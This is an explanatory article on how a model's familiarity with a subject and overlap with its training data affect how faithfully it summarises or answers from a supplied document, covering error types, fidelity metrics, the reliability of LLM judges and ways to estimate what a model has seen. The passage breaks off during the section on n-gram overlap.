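# How topical familiarity and training-data overlap affect the fidelity of language model outputs

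## What do fidelity, familiarity and training-data overlap mean?

The fidelity of a language model's output, which many papers call faithfulness, is the extent to which the output contains only what a given document supports. The term applies whenever someone asks a model such as ChatGPT or Claude to summarise a report, translate a letter or answer a question about a contract. The model can draw on both the document and what it learned from its training data, so two properties of the document may affect fidelity. Topical familiarity is how much the model learned in training about the document's subject. Training-data overlap means that the training data contains the document, a near copy of it, or the output the user wants.

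### Two sources of information

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. During training, developers run the model over web pages, books and other collections, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens which really came next become more probable. In symbols, training minimises

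−Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₍<t₎),

where xₜ is the token at position t, x₍<t₎ is everything before it, and θ stands for the parameters. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, point out that every term in this sum rewards agreement with the training text and none refers to truth. A falsehood that many pages repeat can end up more probable than a fact that few pages mention.

A language model has to store many facts in its parameters to predict text well. For example, it can't reliably predict the next word after "the capital of Burkina Faso is" without that fact. A model's stored knowledge, which papers often call parametric knowledge, is what it learned in this way and can use without being given the text. Researchers usually measure it with a closed-book test, in which they ask the model a question without providing the document.

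A model can have little stored factual knowledge and still make good use of a text it is given. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text. On LAMA, a set of factual queries, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters got 34.7% right closed-book, while the equivalent model trained on anonymised text got 3.9%. But the paper reports that on questions that came with a passage to read, the anonymised-text models' stated confidence tracked their accuracy better than the ordinary models' did. Their average calibration error was 0.091, against 0.128 for the ordinary models.

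A model's stored knowledge also ends at its training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives June 2026 as the cutoff for its current models. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's effective cutoff often differs drastically from the reported one, and varies between sources within the same training data. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which their answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's own answer, when asked, was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. So a document from the last year or so before a declared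 cutoff may or may not have had a lasting effect on the model. If anyone can download a model's parameters, its cutoff can at least be no later than its release date.

The user supplies the document in the prompt, whereas stored knowledge is in the model's parameters, θ. The model produces its answer one token at a time, each with probability P_θ(next token | document, instruction, answer so far). The document and the stored knowledge therefore both affect every token, and the calculation does not label words as coming from one or the other.

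Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the document contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, distinguishes this from disagreement among several documents and from inconsistency within stored knowledge, and stresses that the task determines which source the model should follow. One test item gives the model a sentence naming David Nutter as director of an obscure film that Gus Trikonis actually directed. The right answer is Nutter if the model is told to answer only from the document, and Trikonis if it is told to answer from general knowledge. Fidelity is a standard for the first kind of instruction.

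### Fidelity is not truth

Factuality is the extent to which an output agrees with the world, whatever the document contains. The difference is easiest to see with a document that has a mistake in it. Suppose a travel brochure contains this passage:

> The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris. The engineers Maurice Koechlin and Émile Nouguier made the first drawings, and Gustave Eiffel's company built it. The tower opened in 1899.

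The tower really opened in 1889. Here are four sentences that a model might put in a summary.

| Summary sentence | Does the document support it? | Is it true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. | Yes | Yes | Faithful and true |
| The tower opened in 1899. | Yes | No | Faithful but false |
| The tower opened for a world's fair. | No | Yes | Unfaithful but true: extrinsic error |
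| Maurice Koechlin's company built the tower. | No | No | Unfaithful and false: intrinsic error |

An intrinsic error misrepresents something in the document, as the sentence about Koechlin does by giving an engineer someone else's company. An extrinsic error adds something that the document does not contain. Either kind can be true or false. If the model had written that the tower opened in 1889, it would have corrected the brochure, but the sentence would still be an intrinsic error because it contradicts the document. Adding that the tower opened for the Olympic Games would be an extrinsic error that is also false.

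These categories come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), in which annotators compared one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC news articles. One article reported Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without mentioning the year of the election. A model and the journalist who wrote the reference summary both correctly added "2016". Annotators found that 73.1% of the journalists' summaries contained material that was not in the article. The models, which had learned from such summaries, added material about as often, but over 90% of their additions were wrong. Those models were small by present standards, and their error rates are long out of date. The comparison with the journalists is still useful because it shows that people who write well about a subject also add information that is not in the text.

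Researchers already disagreed about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues favoured accepting additions that improve a summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge. This has some merit when the reader wants to learn about the subject. It works badly when the reader needs to know what a particular contract, witness statement or medical record contains, because a plausible addition is then the hardest error to notice. Later work has distinguished true additions from false ones. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, sort extrinsic errors into factual, nonfactual and outdated ones. Outdated errors are statements that were once true, such as a description of a former president as president.

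The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. "Hallucination" is the common word for output without a proper basis, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping schemes for classifying it. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) draws a similar distinction to the one above, using "faithfulness hallucination" for a departure from the supplied text and "factuality hallucination" for a departure from real-world fact. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) use "faithfulness" for agreement with either the source or the truth, combining the two standards. But they note that one can check a summary against its source alone, whereas checking the answer to an open question requires a reference answer from elsewhere.

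The most confusing variation concerns the word "extrinsic". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies it to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. By this definition, a model with a September 2023 cutoff does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, because the answer matches what it learned, even though Paris has hosted the Games since. The definition suits questions that come without a document. It is of little use for a summary, where the question is whether added information is in the source, and where few people could search the training data anyway. For intrinsic errors, the paper follows the older usage. Its example is a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked where the Games took place according to the document is right about the world but unfaithful to the text.

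### Familiar subjects and familiar texts

"The model has seen this before" can describe two different conditions. A model may have stored a lot of knowledge about a document's subject without having been trained on the document, or it may have been trained on the document but have learned almost nothing else about the subject.

| | Text in the training data | Text not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
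| **Familiar subject** | A classic novel | Today's article on a famous politician |
| **Obscure subject** | A little-read web page | An internal company memo |

Today's article on a famous politician cannot have been in the training data, so the model cannot be repeating it. It can still add to it. If the politician left office after the training cutoff, a summary that supplies the old title would contain exactly the outdated kind of extrinsic error. The memo offers no such material on its particular subject, although general knowledge of how companies work may still colour the output. With the web page the open question is how much of it the model retained, because presence in the training data does not guarantee that a model can reproduce a text or answer questions about it. (Memorisation has stricter definitions of its own.)

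The novel is the extreme case. The training data probably contains its full text, along with plot summaries, study guides and reviews that already answer the questions people ask about novels. When such overlap involves test material, researchers call it contamination, and the score then partly measures recall of the test.

Familiarity and overlap both come in degrees. A subject may be famous, obscure or unknown, and a text may appear in the training data once or thousands of times, in full or in quotation. The two also tend to go together, because people write more about famous subjects and widely copied texts become famous. If an experiment compares classic novels with company memos, both familiarity and overlap change, so the experimenter cannot tell which one made the difference.

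### What a correct answer leaves open

Suppose a model receives the full text of *Pride and Prejudice* and correctly answers that Elizabeth Bennet marries Mr Darcy. It may have used the last chapters, but it could also have given the same answer without the text. When a document agrees with the model's stored knowledge, the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) focuses on such cases.

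Language models can answer a large share of questions about literature without being given the text. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a reading test from 103 novels, starting with 11,584 questions and answers drafted by a language model. After checking that the answers were correct and the questions realistic, they put the questions to four leading models without the books and removed every question that any of the four got right. Only 1,124 questions passed all the filters, and most of the rest were removed at the closed-book step. Lucky guesses inflate the number removed somewhat, since one correct answer was enough to remove a question. Even so, a high score on the unfiltered set would have been weak evidence of reading ability.

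In a smaller comparison in *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a model without the literary text answered 44.1% of questions correctly, as graded by another language model, while two systems with access to text reached 91.5% and 86.8%. The text must account for most of that gap. For the rest of the correct answers, either the text or what the model had already learned would have been enough. The closed-book model failed to support any of its answers with passages quoted fully word for word.

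Longer outputs have the same ambiguity in a milder form. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to summarise 150 public-domain novels, once from the full text and once from only the title and author. The models produced summaries even without the text, but these were shorter (477 tokens on average against 763) and passed over 42% of the chapters instead of 27%. The share of sentences that matched no chapter of the book rose from 5% to 23%. Another model did the matching, with some errors, and an unmatched sentence may be harmless background, so 23% is not a rate of invention. The comparison still shows that the full text contributed a good deal, which a reader could not tell from one competent summary of a famous novel.

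To separate the sources, an experimenter has to make them disagree or remove one. The closed-book test removes the document. A fictitious counterpart is a copy of a real document with invented names, dates and numbers, so most of the model's stored knowledge no longer applies. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made such copies of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics. They used rules to keep the dates in order and the sums correct, so that each question required the same reasoning without the familiar facts.

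### Two opposite expectations

Familiarity should improve fidelity, because documents leave things out and background knowledge helps a model work out who is who, what an abbreviation stands for or which of two readings makes sense. In the experiment by Tighidet and colleagues, all nine models did worse on the fictitious copies than on the originals when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The summaries studied by Maynez and colleagues offer weaker evidence of the same effect. Two of their models shared the now standard transformer design, but only one had been trained on a large body of general text before its training on news summaries. That model's summaries were fully faithful 26.9% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the other's. But such prior training also teaches grammar and style, so familiarity with the subject can't account for the whole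 difference.

Familiarity could just as plausibly reduce fidelity, because a model can only add information it already has. Ramprasad and colleagues found more unsupported sentences in summaries of news than in summaries of medical articles and legal bills. They hypothesized that the models were inserting stored knowledge about subjects well covered in their training data. The study covered only 50 articles per field and two models from before 2024.

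One example from Maynez and colleagues fits both expectations. An article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States, without making clear that Obama holds it. A journalist who knows that he does writes "President Obama" in a summary of the article. This knowledge helps the journalist understand the article, but the journalist also uses it to add a detail that the article does not support.

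The two expectations are compatible because they concern different errors. If both are right, models should make more intrinsic errors on unfamiliar documents, by misreading them, and more extrinsic errors on familiar ones, by adding information that isn't in them. A single fidelity score that combines both kinds of error could then rise, fall or stay flat as familiarity increases, depending on which kind the task makes easier to commit.

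## How is fidelity to a document measured, and how reliable are the measures?

Measures of fidelity count how many pieces of an output its document supports. They differ in the size of the pieces and in who or what checks them. Many of the checkers are language models, so their own familiarity with a subject can affect the score.

### Counting supported pieces

Researchers usually treat expert annotation as the standard for judging other methods. Ramprasad and colleagues hired two specialists per field: linguists for news, attorneys for legal bills and doctors for biomedical articles. The specialists marked every summary sentence that contained information the document neither stated nor made easy to infer. A summary's score was the share of its sentences they marked. In a second round, they classified the errors and searched the web to see whether the additions were true. The work cost about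 $3,000, so few studies do it on a large scale.

One sentence can combine supported and unsupported material, so many newer methods split the output into claims, each a single checkable statement. They then compute

claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the output.

*RankJudge* (2026), for example, instructs a language model to extract each specific number, name or cause from an answer and mark whether it is grounded in the document. Paraphrases and reasonable inferences count as grounded.

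The travel brochure in the previous section, which wrongly dates the Eiffel Tower's opening to 1899, can serve as a worked example. Suppose a model writes this summary:

> Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower in Paris. The tower opened in 1889 for a world's fair.

The summary makes four claims. The brochure supports the claims about the builder and the city, contradicts the one about the year and does not mention the fair, so claim precision is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. All four claims are true, but fidelity depends only on whether the brochure supports them. Counting by sentence also gives 0.5, because the brochure fully supports one of the two sentences. A strict rule for whole outputs gives the summary 0, because it fails any output with an unsupported sentence.

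If another model writes only "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris," its claim precision is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, although it leaves out almost everything. Claim precision can't detect omissions because it counts only what the output contains. Detecting them requires listing the document's key facts and computing the share that the output covers, which is called claim recall. The brochure has about five key facts: the Champ de Mars, the city, the makers of the drawings, the builder and the opening year. The longer summary covers two (0.4) and the short one covers one (0.2). *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) scores claim precision and claim recall separately for this reason. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), physicians list the claims that a faithful summary of medical evidence should contain. The paper reports a fabrication rate and an F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both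 high.

Real summaries can also be faithful but very incomplete. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) collected human judgments of summaries by nine models in nine fields. On long documents other than dialogues, the now old Claude 2.1 had the highest faithfulness, at 99.3%, but its summaries covered only 32.0% of the key facts. If a model wrote shorter and more cautious summaries of documents on unfamiliar subjects, a precision score alone could make it look better at those subjects.

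### Automatic checkers

The oldest automatic metrics, such as ROUGE, count the word sequences that an output shares with a reference text. They penalise synonyms, and they give connecting words as much weight as names and dates. Other metrics turn both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure how close the lists are. Malin and colleagues point out that two sentences can score as very similar on these metrics just because they are about the same topic, even if they state different facts.

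Entailment metrics use a model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. In the simplest version of SummaC, which Philippe Laban and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model compares every document sentence dᵢ with every summary sentence sⱼ. The metric keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages over the n summary sentences:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ E(dᵢ, sⱼ),

where E is the estimated probability that sⱼ follows from dᵢ. With invented but plausible values, the longer Eiffel Tower summary might come out like this:

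| | "…company built the Eiffel Tower in Paris." | "The tower opened in 1889 for a world's fair." |
|---|---|---|
| Brochure sentence on the location | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Brochure sentence on the drawings and builder | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Brochure sentence on the opening | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| **Best score** | **0.60** | **0.10** |

The average is 0.35. The summary's opening sentence scores only 0.60, even though the brochure fully supports it, because the brochure names the builder and the city in different places. The metric therefore tends to give lower scores to summaries that combine information. Another version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a learned function of all the scores in a column.

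QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, picks out phrases in the summary, generates a question that each phrase answers, and checks whether the document gives the same answer. For example, the answer to "When did the tower open?" is 1889 in the summary but 1899 in the brochure, which reveals the error. The brochure has no answer to "What did the tower open for?", so the metric also detects that the summary added a purpose. Malin and colleagues note that such metrics depend on both the model that writes the questions and the model that answers them, so a vague question or a wrong answer can make a faithful summary look unfaithful.

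An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output according to written instructions. The instructions define what counts as an error, and they vary widely. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checks clinical claims against quotations from medical guidelines, and its judge must use "no outside or world knowledge". *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) has a judge compare answers to general questions with a reference answer, and does not count correct details missing from the reference as hallucinations. The world's fair example would fail under the clinical instructions but pass under the second set. The more lenient rule is sensible for general questions because reference answers are rarely complete. But it measures something close to factuality, so it would miss the true additions that familiarity with a subject makes possible.

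### How reliable are human labels?

Human annotators often disagree. In the study by Ramprasad and colleagues, both news annotators rejected a sentence that named "Jeffrey Silberman" as winner of a prize for the best book in the English language. Each had found a real fault, but they classified the error differently. One called it intrinsic because the article did not support the part about the English language. The other called it extrinsic because the article did not give Silberman's first name.

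Agreement on which sentences contained errors was 91% for news, 79% for bills and 93% for biomedical articles. These figures look reassuring, but most sentences had no error, so even annotators who marked sentences at random would usually have agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, which measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, was 0.65 for news, 0.17 for bills and 0.11 for biomedical articles. The biomedical figures imply a chance agreement of about 92%, so the doctors had hardly any room to agree more often than chance. The low kappa doesn't mean they were careless, but their labels contain little information about which summaries are worse.

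Showing annotators an AI's verdicts can raise their agreement without making their labels as reliable as that agreement suggests. The crowd workers who annotated *UniSumEval* saw a language model's verdict on each sentence before giving their own. In a trial, their agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.63 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) once they saw the model's verdict and reasons. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) later had two specialists recheck 624 of those sentences for *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*. The crowd workers' labels had a balanced accuracy of 80%, and 95% of their wrong labels matched the model's suggestion. When annotators instead saw arguments for and against each sentence, balanced accuracy was 93%. If the model's stored knowledge leads to a wrong verdict and an annotator accepts it, the human label contains the same error.

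Most benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that annotators often label summaries as if it were enough for most sentences to be faithful. They had five LLM judges grade each sentence in four benchmarks, then compared the human label for the whole summary with both the lowest and the average sentence score. The average matched the human labels better for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

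They also looked at summaries that humans had labeled faithful although all five judges objected to at least one sentence. In one benchmark, these made up 40% of the summaries labeled faithful. An annotator rechecked 28 of the disputed sentences from that benchmark and found 22 unfaithful. An automatic metric that closely matches such labels may be lenient in the same way. An isolated extrinsic error in an otherwise accurate summary is the kind of error these labels miss.

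### Do metrics work equally well in every field?

Ramprasad and colleagues compared four automatic metrics with their experts' sentence labels. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that a metric ranks summaries exactly as the experts do and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| Metric | Method | News | Legal bills | Biomedical articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
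| QuestEval | Questions and answers | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC, simplest version | Entailment | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv | Entailment | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

All four metrics did best on news and worst on biomedical articles. The researchers caution that the biomedical summaries had few errors, about 0.16 faulty sentences each, which makes it hard to test a metric on them. Errors were nearly as common in summaries of legal bills as in news summaries, so a lack of errors can't explain why the metrics did worse on bills than on news. But the attorneys' labels were not very consistent, and no metric can closely match inconsistent labels. The metrics probably work less well on bills, but these figures can't show how much less.

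Metrics are not always more reliable on news than on other kinds of text. In *UniSumEval*, QAFactEval's correlation with human scores was only 0.14 on news, against 0.45 on how-to articles, 0.19 on medical literature and −0.07 on government reports. (These are correlations of scores, not of ranks.) The benchmark's texts were chosen because they were likely to cause errors, and many of its summaries came from newer models. Lee and colleagues attribute the uneven results of question-answering and entailment metrics to their training on particular kinds of data.

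LLM judges did better overall, but their agreement with human scores depended heavily on how much text they graded at a time. When GPT-4-turbo graded whole summaries, its correlation with human scores was 0.65 on news and −0.14 on medical literature. When it graded them sentence by sentence, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.55. The model's knowledge of medicine was the same both times, so unfamiliarity with the subject was not the main reason for the poor medical result. But smaller pieces are not always better. FActScore, which splits text into atomic facts, had correlations near zero in every field because the splitting often produced overlapping or incorrect facts.

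LLM judges can be less reliable in one language than in another, even when the subject stays the same. Min and colleagues translated 150 English documents into Chinese and tested four LLM judges on summaries in both languages. For faithfulness, the judges' correlations with human scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.67 in English and from 0.41 to 0.59 in Chinese, and each judge did worse in Chinese. The judges scored different summaries in each language, so this comparison isn't perfectly controlled either.

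The choice of judge also affects the result. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short hotel highlights, found that some LLM judges consistently marked too many errors and others too few. Min and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower.

### When a judge already has an answer

An LLM judge should compare an output only with the text it receives, but what it learned in training can affect the verdict. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested this by asking language models whether one sentence follows from another, after replacing the premise with a random one so that the right answer was always no. The models answered yes more often when the conclusion was one they had rated as true. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*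 (2024) likewise describes a drop in performance when the right answer conflicts with what the model treats as true. A judge with this bias could accept the claim about the world's fair as supported by the brochure because the tower really did open for one.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested thirteen LLM judges directly. For each question they had the dataset's original reference answer and a false one that they swapped in. They also wrote two answers to grade, one matching each reference. For "Who played the Elephant Man in the film?", the original reference is John Hurt and a swapped one is Dwayne Johnson. A judge that receives "Dwayne Johnson" as the reference should accept an answer naming Johnson and reject one naming Hurt, whatever it knows about the film. Accuracy with reference *a*, either the original or the swapped one, is

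ACC(a) = (1/2N) Σᵢ Σ_b 1[v̂ᵢ(a,b) = vᵢ(a,b)],

where N is the number of questions, b is the answer being graded, v̂ is the judge's verdict and v is the right verdict: "correct" if a and b match, "incorrect" otherwise. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the verdicts agree and 0 when they don't. A judge that accepted everything would score 50%.

The questions came from four datasets, including SciQ (science) and NQ-Open (general). In a random swap, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In a plausible swap, it was a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The last two columns show how many percentage points a judge's accuracy fell after a swap.

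| Judge | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, random swap | Drop, SciQ plausible swap | Drop, NQ-Open random swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 16.4 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 22.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 19.1 | 28.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 10.4 | 14.6 |
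| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 16.5 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 15.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 13.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 9.2 | 30.8 |

GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on SciQ under random swaps, while GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Larger models in a family were not consistently better, and the reasoning versions of Qwen-3 did better than the ordinary ones.

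When judging against a randomly swapped SciQ reference, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched it. Qwen-2.5-72B more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting only 23.1% of the true answers that contradicted that reference.

Random swaps can produce absurd reference answers, such as the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, which a judge might reasonably treat as a mistake. But absurdity can't fully explain the drop, since GPT-4o still lost 22 points on SciQ when the swapped answers were plausible.

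Further tests suggested that the judges' stored knowledge was the cause. Every judge's accuracy fell more when the researchers swapped in famous people than when they swapped in obscure ones. The drop was small for questions whose answers change quickly, on which a judge is less likely to have a firm answer. The researchers also took questions that a judge answered differently from the dataset and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The gap in accuracy between original and swapped references then almost disappeared, so the judges could apply a changed reference when it agreed with what they had learned.

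Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference helped only a little, reducing its drop on SciQ under random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. In all 50 written explanations that the researchers inspected, GPT-4o used its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

This study tested question answering with short reference answers, and Lee and colleagues say it does not establish that the same thing happens with summaries. If it does, judges would overlook extrinsic errors that are factually true, mainly on familiar subjects, making models look more faithful there than they are. Judges would also report errors in summaries that correctly follow a document when the document contradicts the judges' stored knowledge. GPT-5's results suggest that choosing the judge carefully could avoid much of the problem.

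### How current benchmarks score outputs

In FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, models write long answers based on web documents of up to 32,000 tokens. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's second version, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge whether the source text supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer, and the score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. To stop models from succeeding with vague answers, the judges also disqualify any answer that doesn't properly address the request, such as a one-line reply that wind energy is clean but has some challenges.

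The researchers checked the judges against human ratings of 320 answers, about 68 of which were not grounded in the document. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini caught about 33 of the 68 and GPT-5 about 46. GPT-5 also rejected about 69 of the 252 answers that humans had accepted. A judge that approved every answer would have caught no errors but still agreed with the humans 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for finding the true rate of unsupported answers. Its documents come from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, but the published results don't break down each model's grounding score by field.

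The company Vectara publishes hallucination rates by field for selected models. Its hallucination leaderboard has models summarise over 7,700 articles in categories such as law, medicine, sports and politics, using only the information in the text. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count as hallucinations, so the leaderboard also reports how often each model answered. Vectara finds fairly consistent differences between categories, but the detector may be more accurate in some fields than in others, and the articles vary in length and complexity, which also affects the rates. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) describes the leaderboard's original version and gives the limitations of current hallucination detectors as a reason for developing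 another method.

Many other recent benchmarks cover a single field and use their own scale. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) scores an answer 0, 1 or 2 depending on how well Canadian case law supports it. *Verifiable by Construction* distinguishes full support, partial support, no support and contradiction, and treats a clinical claim as contradicted if the quotation contradicts any point in it. A higher score in law than in medicine on such tests may only reflect a more lenient scale. To learn whether familiarity changes fidelity, researchers need to apply the same scoring rule to familiar and unfamiliar documents and check the scorer against human judgments on both.

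## How can anyone tell what a model has seen before?

Only a few developers publish their training data. Researchers can search that data directly, but for other models they have to infer what the model has seen from outside evidence, such as Wikipedia readership, or from the model's own answers. Estimates of a model's familiarity with a subject are rough but usable on average. It is much harder to establish that a particular text was in the training data, especially for recent commercial models.

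### Familiarity with a subject

The easiest measure is how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used monthly page views as a proxy for how often the web discusses a person, place or work. They chose views over counts of mentions because counting across billions of tokens takes a great deal of computing and can give noisy results, and because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data. They tested ten models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 short questions, without letting the models look anything up. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 and about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Page views are therefore a rough guide to what a large model knows on average, but they help little in predicting whether it knows a particular fact.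 They also reflect readers' interest, which a news event can raise long after the model's training cutoff.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents in open training data. For the question of where Dante was born, their software counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a model trained on open data, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

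These counts are imperfect too. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting mentions of Dante alone would be easier, but such counts no longer predicted accuracy when the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. Counts from five separate collections of training text put the questions in much the same order, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97, so counts from an open collection can probably stand in for counts from a secret one.

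People who had the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, so questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that models learn facts because those facts appear often in the training data.

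A closed-book test measures the model itself, so it works even when the training data is secret. Its main weakness is that a model can guess the right answer. Mallen and colleagues found that models could often infer someone's nationality from their name, and that models tended to give the most common answer, such as "red" for a question about colour. The test also can't show whether the model learned a fact from the document in question or from other pages on the subject.

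Another method is to give a model only an article's title, ask it to write the article, and score how much of the result overlaps with the real one. Researchers have used this to compare whole fields, but a title already reveals a lot. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, gave models the title of a scientific paper and asked them to rate how likely an original passage, a reworded copy and an unrelated passage were to come from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated them in the right order 74% of the time for papers from 2020, and 76% of the time for papers that appeared after its training cutoff. It evidently didn't need to have seen a paper to judge which passages were likely to come from it. Overlap in a generated article may likewise come from stock phrases and sensible guesses.

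### Searching for a text

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. To look for a text in training data, a program splits the text into n-grams and computes

overlap = n-grams of the text that occur in the training data ÷ all n-grams of the text.

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* contains the line "Of course if Tom was home he'd put it right in a moment." It has 13 words, so it has 13 − 3 + 1 = 11 three-word sequences, from "of course if" to "in a moment". Suppose for simplicity that this line is the entire training data and someone checks three other versions of it.

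| Version | 3-grams found | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| If Tom was home, of course, he'd put it right in a moment. | 7 of 11 | 0.64 |
| Tom would fix it straight away if he were here, naturally. | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Claro que si Tom estuviera en casa, lo arreglaría en un momento. | 0 of 10 | 0 |

All three versions mean the same as the original. Moving two words breaks four of the matches, while the paraphrase and the Spanish translation share no three-word sequence with the original. Exact matching therefore misses both, even though a model could learn the same information from any of the versions.

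A high overlap on short n-grams may only mean that the wording is ordinary, because phrases like "in a moment" are common. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched RedPajama, an open collection of 1.3 trillion tokens, for the wording of ordinary questions from the NQ-Open dataset, and found 95% of the 3-grams, 79% of the 4-grams and 56% of the 5-grams. Longer n-grams are more distinctive, but changing one word can break up to n of them.

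The study mainly tested whether such counts help predict wrong answers. The researchers used two models trained on RedPajama, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which provide no document, and from CoQA, in which the model reads a passage and usually answers with a short phrase from it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it did not match a reference answer. This measures factuality for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and it comes close to measuring fidelity only for CoQA.

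Questions with more common wording were slightly more likely to be answered correctly when the model had no document. The AUC was about 0.6, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a correct answer) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The probability that the model assigned to its answer predicted correctness better on all three datasets. The table shows how often simple classifiers correctly labelled the 7-billion-parameter model's answers as right or wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

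| Dataset | Answer's probability, one threshold | Answer's probability, decision tree | Decision tree with word counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 69.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% |

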